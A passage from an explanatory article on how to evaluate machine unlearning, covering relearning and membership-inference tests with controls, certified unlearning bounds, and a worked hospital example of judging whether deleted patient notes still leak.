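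However, the birthdays were also the facts that relearning recovered least well. When Deeb and Roger taught them to a model and then removed them, two of the three unlearning methods kept recovery rates below 35%. The rates of 88% and above come from facts for which no control was possible, since nobody has a version of Llama 3 that was never trained on them. Deeb and Roger's argument that the facts are independent is plausible. For example, one question requires choosing the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain from 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978, and knowing when other events happened would hardly help.

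But independence is easy to misjudge. In an earlier version of Deeb and Roger's study, a few of the invented names accidentally appeared twice with different birthdays, and relearning recovered the removed information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, they replaced the repeated names, and most of the recovery disappeared for those two methods.

The answer format also remains a problem, because the recovery rates come from multiple-choice questions. Hu and colleagues found that relearning raised the multiple-choice accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU from 31% to 48%, close to the 52% it scored before unlearning. Its written answers barely improved, from 1.9 to 2.2 on a ten-point quality scale, compared with 5.9 before unlearning.

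*UNO* (2025) included a control that the other tests lacked, models retrained without the forgotten data. It applied the same relearning attack, with 20 examples and 50 training steps, to unlearned and retrained image generators. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, every unlearned model recovered more of the forgotten content than the retrained model learned from the attack. But the results differed sharply between datasets, and each came from a single run with 128 generated images.

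A failed relearning attack needs checking as well. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 unlearned models and found that some recovered little because unlearning had already ruined their general behaviour. Recovery is also hard to compare between models that appeared to have forgotten different amounts before the attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore saves many versions of each model during unlearning and compares those with nearly the same accuracy on the forget set.

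A small recovery is hard to interpret without a control. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model retrained on two of five forgotten topics correctly answered 9 of 60 questions about the other three after 1,000 steps, up from 3 after 200. To judge whether the model remembered those nine answers, we need to know how many a model that never saw the data would get right after the same training.

Relearning tests are also better at detecting content that was repeated in the training data. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of names that included a particular pair, made it unlearn them, and then retrained it on text containing only the first name of the pair. Their longest relearning run always recovered the second name when the pair had occurred seven times, but no run recovered it when the pair had occurred once. A relearning test might therefore miss a diagnosis that appears in a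 single discharge letter, even if the model still retains it.

### A membership score that rates retraining as perfect

Membership tests need a reference point because even a model retrained without the forget set rarely gets a perfect score. Some records look like training data whether or not the model was trained on them. If the forget set contains many such records, the attack will seem to work on a model that was never trained on any of them.

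Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, solve this with a game modelled on those that cryptographers use to define security. The evaluator divides the data into a retain set, a forget set and an equally large set of unseen records. The provider trains on the retain and forget sets and then unlearns the forget set. The attacker receives the unlearned model and records drawn from either the forget set or the unseen set, and must say which. The attacker's advantage is

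| P(says "forgotten", given forgotten records) − P(says "forgotten", given unseen records) |,

where each probability is an average over all possible divisions of the data. The unlearning quality is 1 minus the largest advantage that any efficient attacker can achieve.

Retraining always scores exactly 1. Every division of the data has a counterpart that swaps the forget set and the unseen set. A retrained model depends only on the retain set, so the attacker sees the same model and the same records in both divisions and gives the same answers. Any bias towards calling a particular record forgotten helps the attacker in one division and hurts equally in the other, so the effects cancel out.

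Nobody can test every division, so Tu and colleagues use one division and then the same division with the forget set and the unseen set swapped, which they call the SWAP test. Two random divisions would not work because some records could be in the forget set both times and others unseen both times, and an attacker could win with a list of those records without looking at the model.

Tu and colleagues also use an example to show why an evaluator can't simply subtract the retrained model's score. An attack on a retrained model gives six records these probabilities of being forgotten: A 0.7, B 0.4, C 0.3, D 0.1, E 0.6 and F 0.8. The attacker flags every record at 0.5 or above as forgotten. One unlearning method leaves traces that add 0.1 to the probability of each forgotten record, and a worse method leaves traces that add 0.2. The table shows how many of the six records the attacker judges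 correctly.

| Forget set | Retrained | Method that adds 0.1 | Method that adds 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| D, E, F | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average accuracy | 50% | 58% | 67% |

If D, E and F are the forget set, subtracting the retrained model's result gives zero for both methods, because the extra 0.1 or 0.2 doesn't move any record across the threshold. An evaluator would conclude that both had worked perfectly. Averaging over the two divisions puts retraining at exactly 50% and ranks the two methods correctly. Subtraction would also rank them correctly after averaging, so the error comes from testing only one division. An evaluator who reports excess leakage in a membership test should therefore swap the two sets and repeat the test.

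The choice of score can reverse a ranking in practice. Tu and colleagues tested classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, using both the SWAP test and an ordinary score, 1 minus the attack's AUC. Better unlearning is meant to raise both scores. SSD is a method that weakens the parameters most important to the forget set.

| Model | Ordinary score | Unlearning quality |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.380 | 0.587 |
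| SalUn | 0.268 | 0.689 |
| SSD | 0.244 | 0.888 |
| Retrained | 0.488 | 0.993 |

A model that has unlearned nothing gets a better ordinary score than models treated with SalUn or SSD. The SWAP test puts the four models in a more believable order, but it still gives 0.587 to the model that has unlearned nothing. As Tu and colleagues acknowledge, this is partly because the available attacks are weak. A quality of 0.888 is therefore less impressive than it seems, and an evaluator should report it alongside the score for the model without unlearning.

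The SWAP test does not avoid retraining either. The mirror-image division requires a second model, trained on the retain set and the unseen records. The hospital would have to train that model on letters it had deliberately kept out, and the result would describe its unlearning procedure on average rather than the model it has deployed.

### Control attacks in disclosure control

Specialists in disclosure control face the same problem with synthetic data, the artificial rows that a generative model produces after training on real ones. Synthetic patient data is supposed to provide general knowledge, such as the fact that heart attacks are common among older smokers. An attacker can use this to guess whether any older smoker has had one, including people whose records were not in the training data.

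Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data*, separate general knowledge from leakage with a tool called Anonymeter. Before training the generator, the evaluator sets aside some real records as controls. The main attack uses the synthetic data to guess facts about people in the training data, and the control attack does the same for the people set aside. The privacy risk is

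(main success rate − control success rate) / (1 − control success rate).

If the main attack is right 90 times out of 100 and the control attack 80 times, the main attack makes ten more correct guesses. A perfect attacker would beat the control by 20, so the risk is 10/20, or 0.5. If the success rates were 20% and 10%, the same ten-point difference would give a risk of only 10/90, or 0.11, so a report should include both success rates as well as the ratio.

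Anonymeter also runs a naive attack that guesses at random. If the main attack does no better, Anonymeter treats the result as void and warns the user, rather than reporting no risk. An unlearning test needs the same safeguard. The hospital should first run its extraction probe on the original model, because if the probe can't extract Anna's diagnosis before unlearning, its failure afterwards isn't evidence that the model has forgotten it.

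The US Census Bureau's attack on its own statistics shows what can happen without a control. According to the Bureau's technical report, *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, agencies had long assumed that aggregate tables revealed less about people than individual records. To test this, the Bureau used the published 2010 census tables to reconstruct each resident's sex, age, race and ethnicity, then matched the reconstructed records to named people.

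In the worst case, the attacker already has the names and addresses from the confidential census file. According to *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, this attacker would make 238 million matches, about 180 million of them correct (58% of the population). The Census Bureau's chief scientist called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming".

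Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, object that the Bureau never worked out how many matches would occur by chance, which they compare to running a clinical trial without a control group. They simulated chance matching and concluded that it would account for most of the Bureau's matches. In a reply to the blog post, Ruggles adds that a real attacker would give up after discovering that most of the reconstructed data was wrong. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* uses an even simpler baseline, guessing that everyone belongs to the majority race or ethnicity of their census block. It argues that such guessing isn't an attack, because the Bureau intends its statistics to show each block's majority.

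The objection to the headline figure is a good one, but comparing against an average baseline can hide the risk to the most vulnerable people. In an invented example, 95 of a block's 100 residents belong to one ethnic group. Guessing that everyone belongs to that group is correct for all but five residents. A reconstruction that correctly identifies the majority and four of those five is only four percentage points more accurate, but it has revealed the ethnicity of most of the minority.

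### When retraining is too expensive

A hospital that fine-tuned an existing model on its letters can often train a control, because it only has to repeat the fine-tuning without the forget set. A developer that needs to remove data from a large model's initial training usually can't. It can use several substitutes, but each can give misleading results.

The developer can run the whole comparison on a smaller model by training it, unlearning the data, retraining without the data and attacking both versions. Comparing a large unlearned model with a small retrained one would make the excess leakage look too high, because the small model knows less about the world and guesses less well. Tu and colleagues found that the ranking of unlearning methods stayed the same across different amounts of data and different model designs, which is encouraging, but they tested only image classifiers. Size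 can also change how a method behaves. For example, NPO preserved other knowledge better on a larger language model. Small models are therefore better for choosing between methods than for estimating how much a large model leaks.

Another option is to attack matched unseen records, as Anonymeter does. The hospital could ask the unlearned model about patients whose letters were never used in training, and compare the attack's success rate with the rate for the forget set. This needs no extra training, but the records in the two groups must be equally hard to guess. If the unseen letters are more recent, they may mention a new drug, and a membership test could separate the groups by date rather than by whether the model was trained on them. The hospital may also have no unseen letter that resembles Anna's, and a good match on average would give little information about her.

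Planted records avoid the matching problem. Before training, the hospital could write 200 letters about invented patients, give each a diagnosis drawn at random from ten, and toss a coin to decide which letters go into the training data. It would later make the model unlearn the planted letters and run the attack on both groups. Because only chance separates the groups, any difference in the attack's results beyond sampling error must come from the training. A model with no memory of the letters would name the right diagnosis about 10% of the time.

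However, the hospital has to plan this before training, and it may not want invented diagnoses in a model that staff consult. An invented patient also appears in only one letter, while Anna may appear in several. In Deeb and Roger's tests, the two methods that held up on planted birthdays failed on facts from the model's initial training, which suggests that planted facts can be easier to remove. A good result on planted letters is therefore likely to overstate how well a method removes anything the model learned earlier.

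## Guarantees that cover every attacker

A control can show that an attack succeeded through the model's memory rather than guesswork, but the result covers only the attacks the evaluator ran. A mathematical proof can also cover attacks the evaluator didn't run. Hayes and colleagues recommend deriving formal bounds on how well any membership attack on an unlearned model could do. Work on certified unlearning has already produced such bounds for some models.

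### What ε and δ mean

Certified unlearning borrows its definition from differential privacy, the technique for limiting each record's influence. Because training and unlearning both involve chance, the definition compares probabilities. Take any set T of possible models, such as those that answer "sarcoidosis" when asked about Anna. A method provides (ε, δ)-certified unlearning if, for every such set,

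P(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in T) + δ,

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact.

The inequality covers every attack on the finished model because T can be any set of models. Whether an attacker reads the weights, asks a thousand questions or trains the model further, the models that lead to a given conclusion form a set, so the inequality applies to them. It limits extraction as well as membership inference. If retrained models output Anna's diagnosis 10% of the time by chance, then with ε = 1 and δ = 0 unlearned models can output it at most about 27% of the time.

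*Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025), a paper on certified methods, explains δ as a small probability of breaking the stricter promise and applies this to unlikely events, but the failure can be total. If the hospital's software retrains properly 99 times out of 100 and otherwise does nothing, it satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, although one patient in a hundred gets no deletion. Even at δ = 0.00001, a provider with 100,000 requests could fail completely on one of them, on average.

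### From ε to an attacker's success rate

Let T be the set of models that lead an attacker to say "this model has forgotten Anna's letter". The true positive rate is then the probability that an unlearned model is in T, and the false positive rate is the probability that a retrained model is. Substituting these into the definition gives

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

The exchanged inequality, applied to the models that the attacker doesn't flag, gives a second limit:

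true positive rate ≤ 1 − (1 − δ − false positive rate) / e^ε.

The lower of the two limits applies. The table assumes δ = 0, and its last column assumes that half of the models are unlearned and half retrained.

| ε | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88% |
| 3 | 20% | 95% |
| 4 | 55% | 98% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.3% |

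At ε = 5, the first formula gives 148%, which is no limit because it exceeds 100%, and the second lowers the limit only to 99.3%. The guarantee still gives some protection against an attacker who can tolerate very few false positives, since the limit is 15% at a 0.1% false positive rate.

An evaluator can also work backwards from a measured attack to the smallest ε compatible with it. The strongest attack on text described earlier flagged 54% of removed sequences at a 1% false positive rate. With δ = 0, e^ε must be at least 54, so ε is at least ln 54, or about 4.0. This estimate ignores sampling error. If the attack flagged 135 of 250 removed sequences and three of 250 unseen ones, 95% confidence intervals would allow a true positive rate as low as 48% and a false positive rate as high as 3.5%, which lowers the smallest compatible ε to 2.6.

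The calculation also assumes that false alarms are counted on retrained models. Membership tests usually count them on unseen records in an unlearned model, and that test did too. The certificate then has to be applied twice, first to compare the unlearned model with a retrained one, and then to compare the retrained model with one that unlearned something else. This raises the allowed ratio to e^(2ε) and halves the smallest compatible ε to about 2.0, before accounting for sampling error.

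Tu and colleagues include this doubling when they prove that certified unlearning limits an attacker's advantage in their game. With δ = 0, the unlearning quality is at least 4 / (e^ε + 1) − 1. This bound is 0.90 at ε = 0.1 but only 0.08 at ε = 1, and it reaches zero at about ε = 1.1. They also trained image classifiers with differential privacy at ε = 50, where the formula gives no guarantee. Their attacks still almost failed, and a classifier that had unlearned nothing scored 0.97, compared with 0.59 for one trained without differential privacy. The scores alone don't show whether the bound is far too loose for these classifiers or the attacks were too weak.

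### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate usually describes one finished model. It doesn't cover an attacker who also kept the original model and can reconstruct text from the pair, even after exact unlearning. It also doesn't cover copies of the data in the retain set. If the hospital removes Anna's discharge letter but keeps her doctor's referral letter, a retrained model can learn the diagnosis from the referral, and an unlearned model with ε = 0 will reveal it as often as the retrained model does.

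The guarantee may not cover the provider's own records either. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2021) distinguishes between hiding the deletion in everything the algorithm stores and hiding it only in what the provider publishes. If a hospital published a model with protective noise but kept the version without noise for the next update, the second, weaker guarantee would still hold, but it would not protect Anna from someone who stole the stored version.

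The definition can also compare the unlearned model with something other than a retrained model. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) mostly compares it with a model that was never trained on the forget set but then went through the same unlearning procedure. This comparison supports the membership claim, because the procedure leaves the same marks on both models, but not the equivalence claim, because the procedure could damage both equally.

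A less obvious gap is that most proofs assume deletion requests don't depend on the models the provider has published. Requests that do depend on them are called adaptive. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) gives a realistic example, in which researchers demonstrate a privacy attack on a minority group and members of that group then ask for their data to be removed. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) describes another. Alice sees no problem with a new chatbot and leaves her data in. After several updates to delete other people's data, the chatbot starts to recite her personal information, so she asks the provider to delete her data.

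*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows that adaptive requests can break even a perfect guarantee, where ε is supposed to be zero. The paper attacks SISA, an exact scheme that splits the training data into portions and trains a separate model on each, using a dataset with two copies of every record. Suppose the hospital has two copies of each letter and puts each copy at random into one of two portions. Outsiders who can query both models can tell which letters have both copies in the same portion, because only one model reproduces them. If the patients in exactly those letters ask for deletion, every remaining letter has one copy in each portion. With 20 letters left, a fresh random split would produce that pattern about once in a million attempts, so the result is easy to tell from real retraining.

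The scheme fails because the published models reveal the random split, and the requests then depend on it. Gupta and colleagues repair the guarantee by using differential privacy to hide the split, but the constants in their proof are too weak for most realistic settings. Five years later, Cianfarani and Cohen report that definitions that assume non-adaptive requests remain popular. Koloskova and colleagues use one such definition.

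The gap matters most if the hospital updates a public model after every request. The hospital can reduce the problem by collecting requests before releasing anything, but then people can't react to the final model. In another of Cianfarani and Cohen's examples, Bob checks a preliminary model, finds nothing about himself and makes no deletion request. The company then processes everyone else's deletions and publishes the weights, and the published model reproduces his data.

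### How far the proofs reach

Most certified methods need a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl, as *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) points out. For models with such a loss, such as logistic regression, the provider can calculate how far removing a record could move the bottom of the bowl and add enough random noise to hide the move. A neural network's loss has many valleys, and removing one record might send training into a different valley.

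Differential privacy during training avoids this problem because the trained model already satisfies the certificate for any single record, without an update. But the guarantee weakens quickly for groups. If ε is 1 for one letter, it is 10 for ten letters, which rules out almost nothing. Sekhari and colleagues (2021) prove in *Remember What You Want to Forget* that a dedicated unlearning method can delete more records when the loss is convex. With n training records and d parameters, their method can delete on the order of n/d^(1/4) records, compared with n/d^(1/2) for differential privacy in general. Ignoring constants, that is 100,000 deletions compared with 10,000 for a model with a million training records and 10,000 parameters.

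Koloskova and colleagues removed the need for convexity in work presented at ICML 2025. Their simplest baseline caps the length of the original model's parameter vector and adds noise once. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise on each parameter must have a standard deviation about 9.7 times the cap, which destroys most of what the model has learned. Their method instead spreads the noise over many small training steps on the retain set and limits either the size of each step or the length of the parameter vector. Each step makes the forgotten records harder to detect, so each needs less noise than the baseline adds at once. Afterwards the provider can train normally on the retain set, because nothing computed from the certified model and the retained data can weaken the guarantee.

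They tested it on networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters, and removed a random tenth of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the larger network needed 10 passes over the data to reach 40% accuracy and 23 to reach 50%, compared with 18 and 30 for retraining. They also certified a small trainable section on top of a larger image network pretrained on public photographs. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, this took 32 passes to reach 60% accuracy, compared with 34 for retraining. A version trained with differential privacy never got above 20%, even at ε = 50.

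The proof works for neural networks, but the savings shrink as the required accuracy rises, and these networks took little compute to retrain anyway. Very large models are also harder to certify, as Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge, because the method adds noise to every parameter. A model with 100 times as many parameters receives about ten times as much noise overall, while the maximum length of its parameter vector stays the same.

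Certified unlearning has still not caught up with large language models. In November 2026, Tiwary and colleagues compared eleven methods for language models and judged them all by experimental scores. A month earlier, Cianfarani and Cohen wrote that unlearning methods were "not yet suitable for large-scale deployments".

The best result at scale comes from exact unlearning. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that records the order of the training examples, the random seeds and the learning rates, and saves copies of the model during training. To delete an example, the system returns to a copy saved before the model first saw that example and repeats the rest of the training with a blank in its place. In a test on a Pythia language model with 2.8 billion parameters, the system deleted a random 5% of the examples, and every parameter then matched its counterpart in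 a separate run that had left those examples out.

This comes close to a certificate with ε = 0, under certain conditions. The provider has to record the training in advance, and the tests covered only further training of existing models, so they don't show how to remove anything from the original pretraining. Replay can also take nearly as much computation as retraining. If the model sees each record once, in random order, one deletion means repeating half of the run on average, and 99 deletions mean repeating 99% of it. The result is also exact only compared with retraining that leaves the deleted records' places blank. Ordinary retraining would close those gaps, which produced different parameters in four tests on a smaller model. For a hospital that fine-tunes a public model on its letters, these conditions are acceptable, and replay is probably a better choice than an approximate method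 that nobody can certify.

### Estimating ε from attacks

Without a proof, an evaluator can still estimate ε by attacking many models. The organisers of the first unlearning competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS did this on a large scale in 2023. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,121 teams took part. Each team was given a model that predicts people's ages from photographs and had to make it forget some of the people it was trained on, in roughly a fifth of the time that retraining would take.

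The organisers ran each submission 512 times on the same original model and compared the results with 512 retrained models. For every photograph in the forget set, they did the following:

1. They recorded each model's confidence in the correct age group, rescaled as in U-LiRA.
2. They tried many rules for telling the two kinds of model apart. Some used one threshold. Others used two and assigned everything between them to whichever kind had the more tightly bunched scores.
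3. For each rule they measured the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR), which is the share of unlearned models that the rule misses, and calculated

   ε̂ = max{ ln((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR), ln((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR) }.

4. They kept the largest ε̂, which belongs to the strongest attack.

The formula comes from solving the two limits on the true positive rate for ε. If δ is negligible, a rule with 5% false positives and 40% false negatives gives an ε of ln(0.60 / 0.05), or about 2.5.

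If calculated from the true error rates, ε̂ would be a lower bound on ε, because a stronger rule could only raise ε̂. The rules used a single number from each model, so they would miss any trace in the probabilities of the wrong age groups or in the weights. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) calls such a number a readout function and recommends certifying readouts as more tractable for complex models. This is sensible as long as the specification limits the attacker to the same readout. A certificate has to hold for every set of models, which no finite number of attacks can establish.

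The number of models also limits the estimate. With 512 of each kind, the smallest error rate above zero is 1/512, so the largest finite estimate is ln 511, or about 6.2. If a rule made no errors of either kind, the organisers set ε̂ to infinity. If exactly one error rate was zero, they discarded the rule, assuming they had too few samples. This avoids some false alarms, but it could also discard a rule that flags half of the unlearned models and none of the retrained ones.

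Sampling error can also push ε̂ above the true ε. Suppose unlearned and retrained models behave identically, but a threshold happens to flag four unlearned models and one retrained one. The estimate is then ln 4, or about 1.4, and searching through many thresholds will often produce a similar result. The competition's use of one original model added another distortion. Triantafillou and colleagues later repeated the evaluation with many original models and found that the single-model evaluation had underrated one of the leading entries. An evaluator who wants a dependable lower bound should choose the rule on one group of models, measure its errors on another and use confidence limits for both error rates.

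To get a single score for forgetting, the organisers gave each photograph points that halved with every 0.5 increase in ε̂, and averaged them. They considered using the highest ε̂ for any photograph instead, but many methods looked similarly bad by that measure, which made them hard to rank. The average is suitable for ranking methods in a competition, but not for someone in Anna's position.

Several of the leading entries beat established methods on this score, although their developers had tuned them to it. The entry with the best forgetting score removed 99% of the model's weights and lost the most once the organisers took accuracy into account. Researchers still use the measure. *When unlearning is free* (2025) used it to test whether developers can save computation by leaving out training examples with little influence. It found no discernible difference in forgetting, but this shows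 only that another attack failed.

Retraining 512 models to evaluate a single deletion is hard to justify, since the provider could deploy one of them instead. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that doing so would defeat the purpose of approximate unlearning. They suggest that a provider could evaluate a method once and reuse it for later requests, but only with strong evidence that it performs equally well on new forget sets. When they applied the leading entries to a dataset of handwritten characters with little or no retuning, some no longer beat the established methods.

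## Turning the results into a verdict

Most hospitals will have to decide from attack results, without proof, whether a model can go into service. This section uses an invented case in which a hospital has fine-tuned a language model on clinical notes, and 400 patients, including Anna, have asked it to remove theirs. Each patient has one note. The hospital applies an approximate unlearning method, then gives the model each patient's name and date of birth and asks for the diagnosis. The evaluator counts a success only if the answer contains, word for word, the sentence from the note that states the diagnosis. A model retrained without these notes would almost never guess that sentence.

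### What no extractions in 400 shows

Suppose the evaluator samples one answer for each of 400 patients and none succeeds. If the average chance of success were p, the chance of 400 failures would be (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰, or less if some patients are more exposed than others. (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ falls to 5% when p is about 0.75%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the average is no higher than 0.75%. Dividing 3 by the number of records gives nearly the same limit.

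The bound covers only this attack, with this wording, these sampling settings and one answer each. It doesn't cover an attacker who asks a hundred times or starts from the first line of the note.

It is also a bound on the average across patients. The evaluator tried only once to extract Anna's note, and failed. A note that leaks in 95% of answers would still fail to leak in one attempt out of twenty, so the upper limit for any one patient is 95%. If every patient gets k attempts and none succeeds, the limit for the most exposed patient falls to 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or 9% for 32 attempts each.

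### Four exposed patients

Now suppose that an attacker can extract each of four of the 400 notes with probability 90% and can never extract the rest. The mean is 4 × 0.9 / 400, or 0.9%, and the maximum is 90%. A marketer who wants as many diagnoses as possible gets three or four out of 400, which makes the model look safe. A prosecutor who wants one of those four has a 90% chance of getting it. The verdict should be based on the prosecutor's figure, because these four patients are exposed even though the other 396 are safe.

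One run of the probe can't show that four patients are badly exposed. It would extract all four of their notes about two times in three, but it would also extract four notes on average if all 400 patients had a 1% chance each. With four successes, the upper limit on the mean chance of extraction is about 2.3% in either case. A second run, which takes another 400 questions, separates the two explanations. Mostly the same names come back if four patients are badly exposed, whereas the chance that any of the four names reappears is about 4% if everyone is slightly exposed.

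Comparing averages with a control can also hide these patients. Suppose the evaluator also accepts answers that name the right diagnosis in other words, so that guesses count. The unlearned model gives the right diagnosis for 48 patients (12%) and the retrained model for 44 (11%). The excess leakage is one percentage point, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points if we treat the two runs as independent. Four exposed patients could account for the entire excess, yet the difference would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. The evaluator should therefore compare the models patient by patient. If the unlearned model names Anna's diagnosis in 90 answers out of 100 and the retrained model in three, sampling error can't explain the gap.

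### Weighting by the chance of an attempt

A custodian who thinks a strong attack unlikely doesn't have to test against a weak attacker instead. Disclosure control offers another way, which is to assume a capable attacker and multiply the result by the chance that one tries. The law firm BLG describes the version that Ontario's privacy commissioner adopted in October 2025, in BLG's *De-identification of personal information and the new IPC Ontario guidelines* (2025):

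overall risk = chance of an attack × chance of re-identification if there is one.

The custodian estimates the first factor for each foreseeable scenario, such as a deliberate attack by an insider, a data breach or accidental recognition, and uses the highest estimate. The overall risk must be below 5% if re-identification would seriously invade someone's privacy, and can be as high as 9% if the effect would be small.

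Suppose only staff can use the hospital's model, and the hospital estimates a 10% chance that someone will target one of the four exposed patients. The overall risk for that patient is 0.10 × 0.90, or 9%, which is too high for medical data. To get the risk below 5%, the hospital would have to bring the chance of an attempt below 5.6%, perhaps by logging queries and limiting which patients each staff member can ask about.

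The 10% is the weak point. Custodians have some experience of attacks on shared files, but the hospital has no comparable record for unlearned models. Multiplying the two factors also hides how the risk could change. A patient's risk may be 9% because attacks are rare, but it rises to 90% if someone steals the model, so a report should give the two factors separately. A patient can also be recognized by accident, without an attacker. A nurse might ask a routine question and get a removed patient's note in reply, which is a reason to include ordinary questions in the test.

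The discount mostly disappears for anything open to the public. IPC Ontario's *De-identification Guidelines for Structured Data* (2016, replaced in 2025) told institutions to assume that someone would attack a public release just to show that it was possible. El Emam and colleagues also assumed an attack when they measured the risk of the Heritage Health Prize file. The same assumption applies if the hospital makes its model's weights public, so the first factor is 1 and the risk for each of the four patients is 90%.

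A model that the public can query on the hospital's server is only slightly safer. If one user in a thousand would try an attack and 5,000 people have access, the chance that at least one tries is 99.3%. Once an attacker has written a script for one patient, running it on all 400 takes little extra work. The discount still makes sense for attacks that depend on something few people know, such as the first line of Anna's note.

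### The 9% limit from clinical trials

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes clinical trial reports from drug applications after the companies have anonymised them. EMA's *External guidance on the implementation of the European Medicines Agency policy* advises companies to measure the maximum risk over all participants and keep it to 0.09, though they can justify a different threshold. Maritsch, Cil and colleagues (2022), in *Data privacy protection in scientific publications*, explain the number as 1/11, the chance of picking the right person from 11 participants who look the same in the data. EMA's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024) still encourage the 9% limit. EMA revised the guidance in May 2025 (*Summary of changes to the 'External guidance'*, 2025), so anyone relying on the figure should check the current version.

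Branson, Good and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*, tested whether the limit protects people. One team anonymised the report of an eye-drop trial until the upper 95% confidence bound of the estimated risk was no more than 0.09. A separate team then tried to identify the 500 American participants, using social media, death records and other sources. It found six suspected matches, all with low confidence, and each took 24.2 hours of work. The drug company didn't have the participants' names, so nobody confirmed whether any of the six was right. In earlier studies, about 23% of suspected matches had turned out to be correct.

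The hospital can copy the practice of comparing the upper confidence limit, instead of the estimate, with the threshold. The threshold is harder to transfer. Someone choosing among 11 identical-looking records has a one-in-eleven chance however long they study the file. But if a model reveals Anna's note in 9% of its answers, an attacker has a better than even chance of seeing it within eight answers and a 95% chance within 32. Those answers take seconds, while each suspected match in the trial report took about three working days.

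The limit can still be useful if it applies to everything the attacker is allowed to ask. Suppose the specification gives the attacker 100 answers per patient. To keep the chance of a leak over all 100 below 9%, the chance per answer has to stay below about 0.094%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,200 answers per patient with no leaks, or 1.28 million for all 400 patients. Generating that many answers would take under three hours at the speed Reisizadeh and colleagues reached for TOFU. Ontario's 5% limit for sensitive data would require about 5,900 answers per patient.

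If the weights are public, the hospital can't control how many questions an attacker asks, so there is no total for the 9% limit to apply to. A clean test then shows only what an attacker could achieve with a stated amount of effort. The 9% limit doesn't suit membership tests either, because a true positive rate alone doesn't show how likely an accusation is to be right.

### Worst case or typical case

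How strong an attacker should the model have to withstand? The closest debate is about differential privacy, whose guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every record except one. In *Differential privacy from axioms*, Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2025) say this scenario seems unrealistic but that protecting against it is desirable.

*The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy* (Steinke and Ullman, 2020) defends the strict standard. It argues that an assumption about what attackers know can be reasonable when the data is released and wrong a year later. Researchers can correct a study that relied on a false assumption, but they can't undo a leak. In one of the paper's examples, an employer learns that two of its employees have expensive medical conditions, which doesn't identify either of them. If the employer then learns that the number was one before you were hired, it can work out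 that you are one of the two.

Their other main objection is that average-case definitions can fail to protect people whose data is unusual. If someone published the average wealth of a hundred Amazon employees who tested positive for COVID-19, and it was over a billion dollars, readers would suspect that Jeff Bezos had tested positive. A patient with a rare diagnosis could be exposed in much the same way among 400 ordinary notes.

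Attacks on unlearned models also keep improving. EMA expects companies to track new re-identification techniques and reassess their risk, and BLG reports that Ontario's typical interval between assessments is two or three years. If a reassessment goes badly, a hospital can take down a model that runs only on its own server, but it can't withdraw weights it has already published.

By contrast, Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* that a worst-case guarantee may be overkill in practice, because differential privacy can stop practical attacks even at values of ε where the formal guarantee is weak. *Differential privacy with partial knowledge* (2019) gives an example in which it is sensible to assume a weaker attacker. If someone knows how 99% of people voted in a large referendum, 100,000 votes are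 still uncertain, which can be enough to hide any one person's vote without adding noise to the result. An outsider is also very unlikely to be able to plant many records in an election or a census.

Meeting the strict standard can make a model less useful. When Xue and colleagues tried differential privacy against their own attack, it worked but risked making the model unusable. Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy*, call it the gold standard for releasing statistics but observe that it has not spread to everyday data protection. A hospital that insists on differential privacy might have to give up a model that helps its current patients to stop an attacker who may never appear. Xia and colleagues found that realistic attackers posed far less risk than the worst case, which supports this concern.

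These reasons justify assuming a realistic attacker, but not averaging over patients. The hospital can limit what the attacker knows and how often they query the model, and still judge the model by its most exposed patient, as the European standard for anonymity also requires. How much stronger the assumed attacker should be than today's realistic one depends on whether the hospital can take the model back. If the model stays on the hospital's own server, the attacker in the specification is enough, provided the hospital repeats the test when better attacks appear. Before publishing the weights, the hospital should assume an attacker who has them, knows the unlearning method and has unlimited time. If the model fails the test, the obvious alternative is to retrain without the 400 notes, since the hospital used them only for fine-tuning.

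### An order of work

The hospital should first set the attacker, the number of questions and the limit, then check that the probe works. Suppose that, with one answer per patient, the probe extracts 120 of the 400 notes from the original model and none from one retrained without them. Extracting notes from an unlearned model would then be evidence that it still retains them, and extracting none would be weaker evidence that it has forgotten them.

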